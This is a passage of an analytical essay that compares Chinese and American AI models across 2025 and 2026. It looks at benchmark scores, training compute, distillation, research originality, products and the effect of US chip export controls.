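CAISI also changed its benchmarks between evaluations. Its July list has no abstract reasoning test and adds ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in web browser software into a working attack. This makes it hard to tell whether Chinese models gained ground when the estimated lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro in April to six months for GLM-5.2 in June. On the eight benchmarks used in both evaluations, GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher than V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond and within about two points of it on the other seven.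 CAISI nevertheless matched GLM-5.2 with an American model four months newer than the one it matched with V4 Pro. Dropping ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, may have shortened the lag as much as any improvement in the models did.

CAISI's standard conditions can also favour one side. It ran all models in the same simple agent program with the same limits on text, and says this is why its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. AISI, which also did no special tuning, thought its own set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models. In July CAISI switched off the safety filters that American companies put around Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so that refusals would not lower their scores. That is the right choice for measuring what the models can do, but ordinary customers get the filtered versions, so for them the gap in hacking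 is smaller than CAISI's scores suggest.

None of these objections supports DeepSeek's two-month figure, because AISI tested V4 Pro separately and found a larger gap. On AISI's short hacking tasks, V4 Pro was comparable to a model five months older. On the simulated network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best American model at hacking even when it came out.

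### Why 3% is not a length of time

Arena calculates ratings from users' votes on a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a lead of d points means that the leader wins a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Stanford reported a gap of 39 points. Under the Elo formula, the leader would win 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, of the votes, so users would prefer the Chinese model's answer about 44% of the time.

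The 2.7% figure comes from dividing the 39-point gap by a rating of roughly 1,450, but the scale's starting point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6%, though the leader would still win 56% of the votes. The share of votes is therefore more informative, but it depends on what users ask and like, and people with easy questions may not notice that one model is better at difficult work.

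LiveBench scores have a natural zero, but the percentage gap still depends on the denominator. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, a difference of 2.8%, which Bloomberg Intelligence rounded to 3%. If the maximum is 100, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14% more. Lea concluded that the two delivered "comparable performance". According to The Business Times, he also noted that only three of the 15 highest-ranked models were Chinese and that such rankings shift.

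The size of the gap can depend on which index is used, even when the same firm produces both. On 27 November 2026 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported scores from Artificial Analysis of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which put the Chinese model 28% behind. Six days later Raschka reported that the same two models scored 368 and 337 on another of the firm's indexes, a gap of 8%.

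Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of eight ECI points, which it compared to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, but Epoch AI put the average lag at four months because other companies' leading models scored between those two and because it allowed for near ties.

### Differences between skills

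In July, Kimi K3 was ahead of every American model on one test and far behind on others. It led a leaderboard where users judge web pages built by models, according to scaling01. It also matched the best American model at writing fast code for AI chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking depended on the kind of test. Each of its short tasks tests a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Its "cyber ranges" are simulated company networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on a range called The Last Ones, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also could not tell whether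 the models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they could not keep to a long plan.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on the same range. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. Moonshot AI's launch benchmarks included no hacking tests, so its announcement did not show this gap.

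GLM-5.3 later raised the level of Chinese models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared its ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their main concern was GLM-5.3's weak safeguards. Barry's estimate of six to seven months, which comes from an index, is a little longer than those five months.

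Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, shows a gap of similar length in an unrelated skill. In September 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of questions about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag means a large difference in score.

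Tests of ability alone leave out price, and Chinese models have become cheaper than comparable American ones. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in cost, performance, security and adoption. By May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with a similar score, on five of seven benchmarks. AISI estimated that one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

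### New versions of an index, and the choice of date

Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index between versions. Ahmed's scores of 65 and 47 came after a recent change of method, so they aren't directly comparable with scores from the summer. Raschka avoided this problem by using the firm's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

The choice of index changes the measured gap for Kimi K3. On the July Intelligence Index, the first American model with a higher score had come out 37 days earlier, while Raschka found a lag of 95 days on the Progress Index. For DeepSeek-R1, the Progress Index gives a lag of 130 days, counted from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview, and the ECI gives 34 days, counted from the release of the full o1. R1 scored close to both American models, so the two indexes differ on which one its lag is counted from.

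Estimates also differ because they use different release dates. Raschka dates a model from the day its weights become public. The 95-day lag for Kimi K3 is consistent with the model matching GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, and its weights coming out on 27 July, Moonshot AI's stated deadline. The lag would be 84 days if measured to K3's launch on 16 July.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot AI published the weights on 4 November, 64 days later. Raschka's figure of 93 days counts from 1 September to the day he wrote. A lag measured to the present grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so it needs a date. Only the 64-day figure can be compared with the lags at release for 2025.

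American developers now sometimes withhold a model from the public, so its date is uncertain too. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company released the model to selected partners on 7 April. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. By scaling01's estimate, the two models score about the same on the ECI. A Chinese model that reached this level could be three and a half months further behind if the gap is counted from 24 February rather than 9 June.

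### Open-weight models in place of Chinese ones

AISI, Barry and Raschka measured the gap between open-weight and closed models. Readers often take such figures as the gap between China and the United States, which was a reasonable approximation for 2025 but is less reliable over a longer period. One of the shortest lags in Raschka's series, 71 days, belongs to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, so an average over the series would include an American model.

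The approximation would also fail if a Chinese company kept its best model closed. That does not seem to have distorted the figures in spring 2026. In Epoch AI's May table, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.08, below the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.60.

In December the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1 with 323 points on the Progress Index. It was 175 days behind at release. Raschka estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of its American counterpart and three months behind the leading closed American model.

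### Is the gap widening?

Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans always describe China as "catching up" or "narrowing the gap", although evaluations over the past year have consistently put its models months behind. The measurements agree that the gap is months long, but they disagree on whether it is growing or shrinking.

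Several series of measurements show the gap narrowing. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months in hacking, and those released in spring 2026 by four to seven months. The gap Bloomberg Intelligence measured on LiveBench fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% in September. Raschka's figure for the lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

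Other figures show the gap steady or growing. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and from seven ECI points to eight. CAISI's trend lines put the gap at roughly eight months, but a straight line through nearly two years of releases could not show a change in the last few months. Ahmed's late November scores put the best Chinese model 18 points behind the leader's 65. The headline's warning that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months is a forecast based on chip shortages and American efforts to stop distillation.

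scaling01 found both directions in the same week. The trends on the Artificial Analysis index had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, while on the ECI they never caught up. Such a forecast extends small differences in slope over many months, and it also inherits whatever bias the index has towards the skills that Chinese developers have been improving fastest.

Raschka's scores may explain why opinion about China turned pessimistic at the end of the year. The closed frontier took 84 days to rise the 14 points from Ergo's level to Kimi K3.1 Pro's, then gained another 31 points in 93 days or less. If that pace continues, a Chinese developer that improves as fast as before will fall further behind. But one jump by one company is weak evidence of a trend, and the lag also grew in late 2025, until the next Chinese releases reduced it.

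In July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, 11 months after its release, and at the end of December 2026 at the earliest. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5 came out and just under seven months after Mythos Preview. But scaling01 used the ECI, on which Kimi K3 had looked weaker, and assumed that Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were about equal. Whether the forecast was too pessimistic about China therefore depends on how Kimi K3.1 Pro scores on the ECI.

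## What were the original estimates measuring?

Every measurement from 2025 and 2026 puts the best Chinese models less than a year behind in test scores. The analysts, executives and officials who said between 2022 and 2024 that China was years behind may have misjudged that gap. But many of them were also talking about chips, borrowed ideas or disappointing chatbots, and the gap can differ for each.

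| Measure | Who seems to have meant it | Lag in 2023 | Lag in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Ding, Dou, Li on Ernie 4.0, probably Tsai | 8 to 11 months | 1 to 8 months |
| Training compute | Raimondo, in part | 25 to 26 months | 22 to 32 months |
| Original research | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least 11 months to adopt a new training method | About 4 months to adopt another |
| Products | Li on Ernie Bot, Qiu, Xiao | 9 months to a public chatbot | No figure in months |

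### Test scores

Ding tied his estimate to test scores more clearly than anyone else, by counting how long Chinese laboratories took to match GPT-3. Nobody can check the June 2023 estimate of "at least two or three years" in the same way against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because the only Chinese model with a score by then was a small one from Baichuan, and GPT-3 has no score.

The comparison became possible five months later, when 01.AI released Yi-34B on 2 November 2023. Yi-34B scored 117.26 on Epoch AI's index, a level GPT-4 had passed 7.7 months (233 days) earlier. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 116.62, which is close enough to count as a tie, and the gap measured from ChatGPT's launch is 11 months. If the researchers whom Toner, Xiao and Ding interviewed were estimating the gap in scores, their figure was at least twice the measured gap.

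### Training compute

The same figure looks accurate for training compute. The table applies the rule for lag at release to Epoch AI's compute estimates, counting the months between the release of each Chinese model and that of the first US language model trained with at least as many operations.

| Chinese model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | First US model with as much | Lag in compute | Lag in score |
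|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 6.1 × 10²³ | Confident | Megatron-Turing NLG | 25 months | 8 months |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | November 2023 | 8.0 × 10²³ | Confident | Megatron-Turing NLG | 26 months | No score |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | GPT-4 | 22 months | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | GPT-4 | 26 months | 4 months |
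| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | GPT-4 | 30 months | 5 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | GPT-4 | 32 months | 7 months |

Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, took 8.6 × 10²³ operations to train. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵. Three of the four Chinese models of 2025 used about a fifth as much as GPT-4.

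None of the speakers said they meant this. Raimondo came closest, because her "couple of years" covered supercomputing and AI chips. Chinese developers have since been blunt about their shortage of compute. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, told a summit at Tsinghua University that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

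The lags in the table are less exact than they look. The largest American training run before GPT-4 with a published size was Google's PaLM of April 2022, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the lag of any Chinese model between PaLM and GPT-4 in size is counted from GPT-4's release. DeepSeek-R1's lag is 22 months by that count, but more than 33 if counted from PaLM, the last American leader it had matched. If Qwen3-Max used over 40% more compute than Epoch AI's speculative estimate, it passed GPT-4, and its lag would be many months shorter. Outsiders also don't know how much compute closed Chinese models such as Ernie 4.0 used. The best-scoring Chinese models may not have been the largest, either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives Doubao Pro, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, as a probable example of a Chinese model that used a lot of compute for its ability.

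Second, training compute has become a worse guide to what a developer spends. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, and in post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. Estimates based mainly on a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on will miss a growing share of the compute developers use.

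Epoch AI has also measured how fast training compute was growing for models made in China and elsewhere. Using data to 7 January 2025, it took the ten largest training runs in each group at each point in time and kept the language models, including those that also handle images or sound. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Since October 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year for the Chinese models and 4.8-fold a year for the others.

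With compute growing 2.9-fold a year, Chinese developers would need two years to reach the level that developers elsewhere had already reached, which implies an 8.4-fold gap. Developers elsewhere, whose compute grew 4.8-fold a year, had covered that gap in about 16 months. An estimate of "two years" would therefore have been right if it meant the time Chinese developers needed to catch up to that level, rather than the time since the others had been at the Chinese level. The result depends somewhat on the statistical method, since another fit to the same data gives Chinese growth of 3.5-fold a year and a wait of a year and a half.

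If both trends had held, the gap would have widened by two-thirds every year. By April 2026 Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total compute had changed little. Spending levels suggest that the gap will not close soon. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a House committee in April, compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

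### Why scores caught up faster than compute

Developers need less compute to reach a given score as they learn how to train models. DeepSeek-V2 nearly matched GPT-4's score in May 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations. The compute used to reach that score had fallen 21-fold in 420 days, or about 14-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60x per Year*, a post on LessWrong, suggests an even faster fall. One participant in the discussion thought that estimate too high but accepted 16- to 26-fold a year as reasonable for benchmark scores, if perhaps slightly high.

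This rate converts a shortage of compute into a delay. If the compute needed for a score falls 14-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach the leader's present score about ten and a half months later, and one with a sixteenth can do so in about 13 months. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice and publishes podcasts, reported similar figures in late 2026. It put American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and cited researchers' estimate that on compute alone China should be about 13 months behind. The measured lag in scores was six and a half months. (The 14-fold rate comes from one Chinese model, so it already includes whatever DeepSeek borrowed from others.)

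General efficiency gains explain why a severe shortage of compute need not mean a lag of many years, but not why the lag was only half what the shortage implies. Epoch AI argues that a lag that short requires the follower to make gains that the leader does not share equally, because if both become four times as efficient, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold.

Chinese developers did become much more efficient, and the mixture of experts is the clearest case. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for pre-training at

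C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that work on each piece of text and D is the amount of text, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴. A model that used all 671 billion parameters every time would have cost 18 times as much to train on the same text. It would probably also have been better, so the true saving is smaller than 18-fold.

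Other methods make a model cheaper to run. Chan lists DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the work a model does to relate each word to earlier ones, and quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer digits. Moonshot AI built Kimi K2 Thinking to run on four-bit numbers. Lower running costs also matter for training, because the method that made R1 a reasoning model requires the model to write a huge number of answers.

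That method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, lets it try, and adjusts it towards the attempts that worked. DeepSeek's version, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and scores each answer against the others:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

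If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6, and training makes answers like the right one more likely. Earlier methods usually needed a second model to predict how good an answer would be. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that model, which saves memory and compute.

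Reasoning let models score higher without much more training compute, at a time when this helped Chinese developers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a model without reasoning released five weeks after R1, took about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, 95 times as many as R1, but scored two points lower. Turning V3 into R1 added only about 6 × 10²³ operations. Alibaba raised Qwen3's score by six points between April and July 2025 with no change in Epoch AI's estimate of its compute.

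American developers could use the same efficient methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about the same as Qwen3, and scored about the same as R1. American developers could match Chinese efficiency and still use more computation, as OpenAI apparently did on GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a speculative figure). The efficient methods explain R1's low cost better than the short lag.

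Chinese developers benefited more than their rivals from what they could get from abroad. Open-weight models helped in the early years, when 01.AI and others borrowed from Meta's Llama, but they can't explain R1, because no American open-weight model was as good. Published research helped throughout. Even when American companies stopped publishing their methods, rivals could see from their products what was possible. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, yet several laboratories released reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners achieved soon after the first one did. It speculatively estimates that o1 used ten times as much compute as R1.

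Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can offset a tenfold shortage of computing power. Even a follower that learned every secret of a leading model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a new one. The leader can also read the follower's papers, and can learn more if the follower publishes its weights.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, records its answers and any reasoning it shows, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The practice is common within companies. OpenAI makes its smaller "mini" models this way, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3.

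DeepSeek's own experiments give some of the best public evidence of what it can do. DeepSeek distilled R1 into older, smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compiled the scores, which are percentages on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
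| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

On MATH, where all the models do well, even the smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score. On harder tests, the loss grows quickly as the model shrinks. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can cut compute severalfold across a broad range of skills, and by more on a narrow one, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also takes surprisingly little data, about 4 billion tokens for R1. But distilled models may be tuned to the tests, and developers still have to run their own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many settings. American companies can also withhold their best models.

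The controversy is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls this "adversarial distillation" and defines it as extracting a US model's abilities at scale through unauthorised access, for a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. Using false credentials or getting round a provider's geographic limits counts as unauthorised. Apart from the access and the beneficiary, the technique is the same one OpenAI uses on its own models.

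Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times what distilling R1 required. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns. According to Chan, these ran through networks of accounts that hid where the requests came from.

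DeepSeek has denied the charge for R1. While *Nature* was reviewing the R1 paper, which it published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used for the base model contained some text written by OpenAI's models. The denial came before Anthropic's accusations.

The allegations come from competitors, and outsiders can't inspect their logs. The competitors can tell from the logs who sent requests and how many, but not how much of the material went into a finished model or how much it improved that model. Still, three American companies have described the same pattern, which is fairly strong evidence that the practice was widespread, and the remaining dispute is mostly about how much it mattered.

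The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap between Chinese and American models, which 80,000 Hours likens to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Fourfold is half of a 16-fold gap in multiplicative terms, since four times four is 16, and it also fits Epoch AI's "several times". But half of 13 months is six and a half, so this estimate would make distillation the entire reason the lag is shorter than the compute predicts, leaving nothing to talent or copied ideas. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, instead describes frontier outputs as an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Chan similarly told the committee that the campaigns were serious but did not fully explain how good the Chinese models had become.

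Chan and the blog post are more convincing about 2025. R1 came out four months after OpenAI first showed a reasoning model, but OpenAI hid that model's full reasoning, the part most useful to copy, from users. A large contribution from copying is more plausible for 2026, given campaigns on the scale that Anthropic describes.

### Original research

Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote in 2023 that Chinese laboratories were following the leaders, mainly by relying on ideas from abroad. *The Illusion of China’s AI Prowess*, a summary of their essay from the Georgetown research centre CSET, highlights the same point. Most observers at the time agreed. *The State of AI in Different Countries*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the key breakthroughs had come largely from the United States and Canada, and that China led in the number of publications and patents but the United States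 led after adjusting for quality.

Ding attributed the pattern to the pressures on the labs. He said OpenAI and DeepMind could experiment freely, while the labs at Alibaba and Tencent had to meet commercial targets, so they put staff and time into a model like GPT-3 only after someone else had shown that the idea worked. DeepSeek's later record fits this explanation, because it was owned by a hedge fund and had no such targets.

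Originality can't be measured directly in months or years, but one can measure how long Chinese developers took to adopt a new method after an American laboratory introduced it. OpenAI published InstructGPT, the method behind ChatGPT, in January 2022. Ding found no Chinese model that used anything like it by the end of that year, a lag of at least 11 months. He suspected that the obstacle was practical know-how that papers don't convey. For reasoning models, the lag from o1-preview to R1 was 4.3 months, even though there was no paper to work from.

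SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* found the same acceleration for open-weight models in general. It describes a cycle in which a frontier laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. With each generation, open models have taken half as long to catch up as before.

DeepSeek also contributed new methods. It introduced GRPO in early 2024, months before o1-preview, and published R1's recipe when it released the model. Multi-head latent attention, introduced with DeepSeek-V2, compresses what a model has to remember about the text so far, and Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. Epoch AI cites GRPO and latent attention as signs of great research taste, but it credits OpenAI and Google with the largest innovations, including modern transformer-based language models, the laws that relate a model's size to its performance,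 and reasoning models. Hassabis's doubt that China could innovate "beyond the frontier" therefore still holds for methods that open up a new kind of model, though it would already have been out of date for methods that make a known kind cheaper.

Epoch AI sees little reason to expect this division to change, because most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments. The best-paid jobs are also in America. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Qian cites research on 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at US institutions in 2019, which found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

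The slipstream argument therefore describes dependence correctly, but dependence is not evidence of a lag of years. A leader has to run all the experiments that fail, while a follower knows from the start which one worked. A small group of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. If following takes that much less work, a laboratory that invents little can stay only a few months behind for years.

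It is less certain whether following is cheaper for Chinese companies. A follower should need fewer experiments, so a larger proportion of its research compute should go to the final training run. Epoch AI tested this using spending figures that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they prepared to sell shares. The proportion was higher at MiniMax, as expected of a follower, but not at Z.ai. Final runs took less than half of the research compute at both companies. Epoch AI calls the evidence, which comes from three companies in all, inconclusive.

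The essay's prediction that Chinese progress would slow if foreign progress did has not been properly tested, because the best American models have kept improving. *America First*, a newsletter essay, returns to the point in the debate about a slowdown, arguing that laboratories that depend on American models would not necessarily pull ahead if the public American models stopped improving. The one partial test is Meta, which led the world in open-weight models until 2024 and then fell behind. Chinese developers did not slow down with it. Their progress didn't depend on Llama, but they could still learn from closed American models, which the earlier essay's argument also covers.

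### Products

Li's two-month estimate, Qiu Xipeng's complaint about productivity tools and Xiao's low opinion of home-built models were all about things people could use. The only clear interval is in availability, where the first approved Chinese chatbots reached the public nine months after ChatGPT, partly because of the state's approval process.

By 2025 the judgement depended on the user, and Chinese models were ahead for developers who wanted one to download and adapt. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief, concludes that Chinese open-weight models seem to have caught up with or even overtaken their global counterparts in capability and adoption. Chan reports that they passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent. This reverses another of Ding's 2023 observations,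 that Chinese companies could not benefit from open-source development as others did.

American companies remained well ahead among consumers and paying businesses. In late 2026 ByteDance's chatbot had about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT had more than twice that many a week. China's six leading AI companies together earned about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic did, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download. These figures reflect prices, marketing and access to foreign markets as much as quality, so they can't be converted into a lag in months.

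Among AI products, quality shows most directly in coding agents, which write and change software over many steps. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes the American advantage there as large, with no sign of shrinking. It attributes this partly to the shortage of chips, which slows each round of improvement.

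## Do gaps of months show that the export controls failed?

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that the American chip controls had failed. 80,000 Hours names Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, among them. The argument is that officials and executives had linked the controls to a lag of years, but the lag turned out to be months. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) gives a similar history, in which some experts estimated in 2022 that the first controls put American technology three or more years ahead, and then "years soon turned to months".

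The link between the lag and the controls was loose from the start. Raimondo connected her "couple of years" to denying China chips, but Tsai said only that the controls had hurt Alibaba. *Chinese Firms Lag Behind U.S. Peers in AI 'By Two Years'* (Sun, 2024) changed Tsai's "probably two years" to "at least two years" and linked it to the restrictions. Toner, Xiao and Ding blamed the lag on borrowed ideas and censorship as well as chips. Chinese developers had also trailed before the chip rules existed.

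That history is also the best evidence for sceptics of the controls. Chinese developers took about a year and a half to match GPT-3 when they could still buy Nvidia's best chips, but they were one to eight months behind in 2025, after two rounds of restrictions. If access to these chips determined the gap, it should have grown. Defenders of the controls have to show that the restrictions had not yet taken effect, that the gap would have closed without them, or that the chips got through anyway.

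### When the controls could first have affected a model

Washington changed the rules several times between 2022 and 2026, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, sales to companies headquartered in China have required a licence since November 2023, wherever the chips go. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that companies that could no longer order chips through overseas affiliates then began to rent computing power abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then relaxed the rules for certain chips.

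| Date | Change in the US rules | What Chinese developers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed to sell China the most advanced chips | Buy chips redesigned to fall under the limits |
| November 2023 | Tighter limits, and a licence for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere | Use their stocks, buy weaker chips made for China, rent abroad |
| April 2025 | Restrictions on the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market | Use their stocks, rent abroad |
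| May 2025 | BIS declines to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Rent abroad, legally |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of certain chips replaces a presumption of denial | Seek chips such as Nvidia's H200, rent abroad |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips in overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Use their stocks and Chinese chips, apply for licences |

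A ban on new sales doesn't affect chips that a company already owns, so its effect on models is delayed. If companies' stocks of chips lasted another year to 18 months, as Tsai forecast in April 2024, the companies ran short between April and October 2025. A model takes months to train and prepare for release, so the shortage should have affected models released from the second half of 2025 onwards.

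R1 came out before that period began. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek trained its models in China and had built up a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips before the bans took effect (reprinted in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025). The newspaper's sources were unnamed, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions. If the sources were right, R1 shows that a company could prepare for the controls, but not how a company fares once it runs out of chips.

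Anyone who says that R1 came too early to test the export controls is admitting that the 2022 rules did little in their first year. Those rules were 27 months old when R1 appeared. Had they been tight, no Chinese company could have added to its stock of useful Nvidia chips during 2023. They left room for workarounds, so BIS tightened them after a year.

The models of late 2025 are a better test, but the result is ambiguous. They came out about when Tsai's chip stockpiles should have been running low, and a shortage would explain why the best Chinese score on the Epoch Capabilities Index barely moved after July. But the later edition of the index shows a slow rise in the same months.

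By then, companies had also found a substitute for their stocks of chips. In the *Financial Times* article, two people with direct knowledge describe a steady increase in offshore training after the April restrictions on the H20, with Alibaba and ByteDance training their latest models in data centres across South-East Asia. The article does not name model versions, so it doesn't show which chips Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. For most other models the evidence is indirect. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips for six leading models. Chinese companies can get these recent Nvidia chips only by renting or smuggling them. If DePue is right, Tsai's forecast was never properly tested, because developers replaced their old stocks with other American chips.

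### What Chinese models would have been like without the controls

Nobody has observed the Chinese developers of 2025 with free access to chips, so the effect of the controls has to be estimated.

One possibility is that the gap would have closed without the controls. Chinese companies wanted more chips than they got. According to ChinaTalk, a House disclosure in November 2026 showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The chips would have added roughly as much computing power as Chinese companies were then renting in total.

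The conversion of computing power into time from the previous section gives a rough idea of what more chips were worth. If the compute needed for a given score falls 14-fold a year, then

lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(14)

where R is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power and ln is the natural logarithm. At the present ratio of about 16, the formula gives roughly six months more than the measured lag. The last column of the table assumes that the advantages of following would still save Chinese developers those six months if they had more chips.

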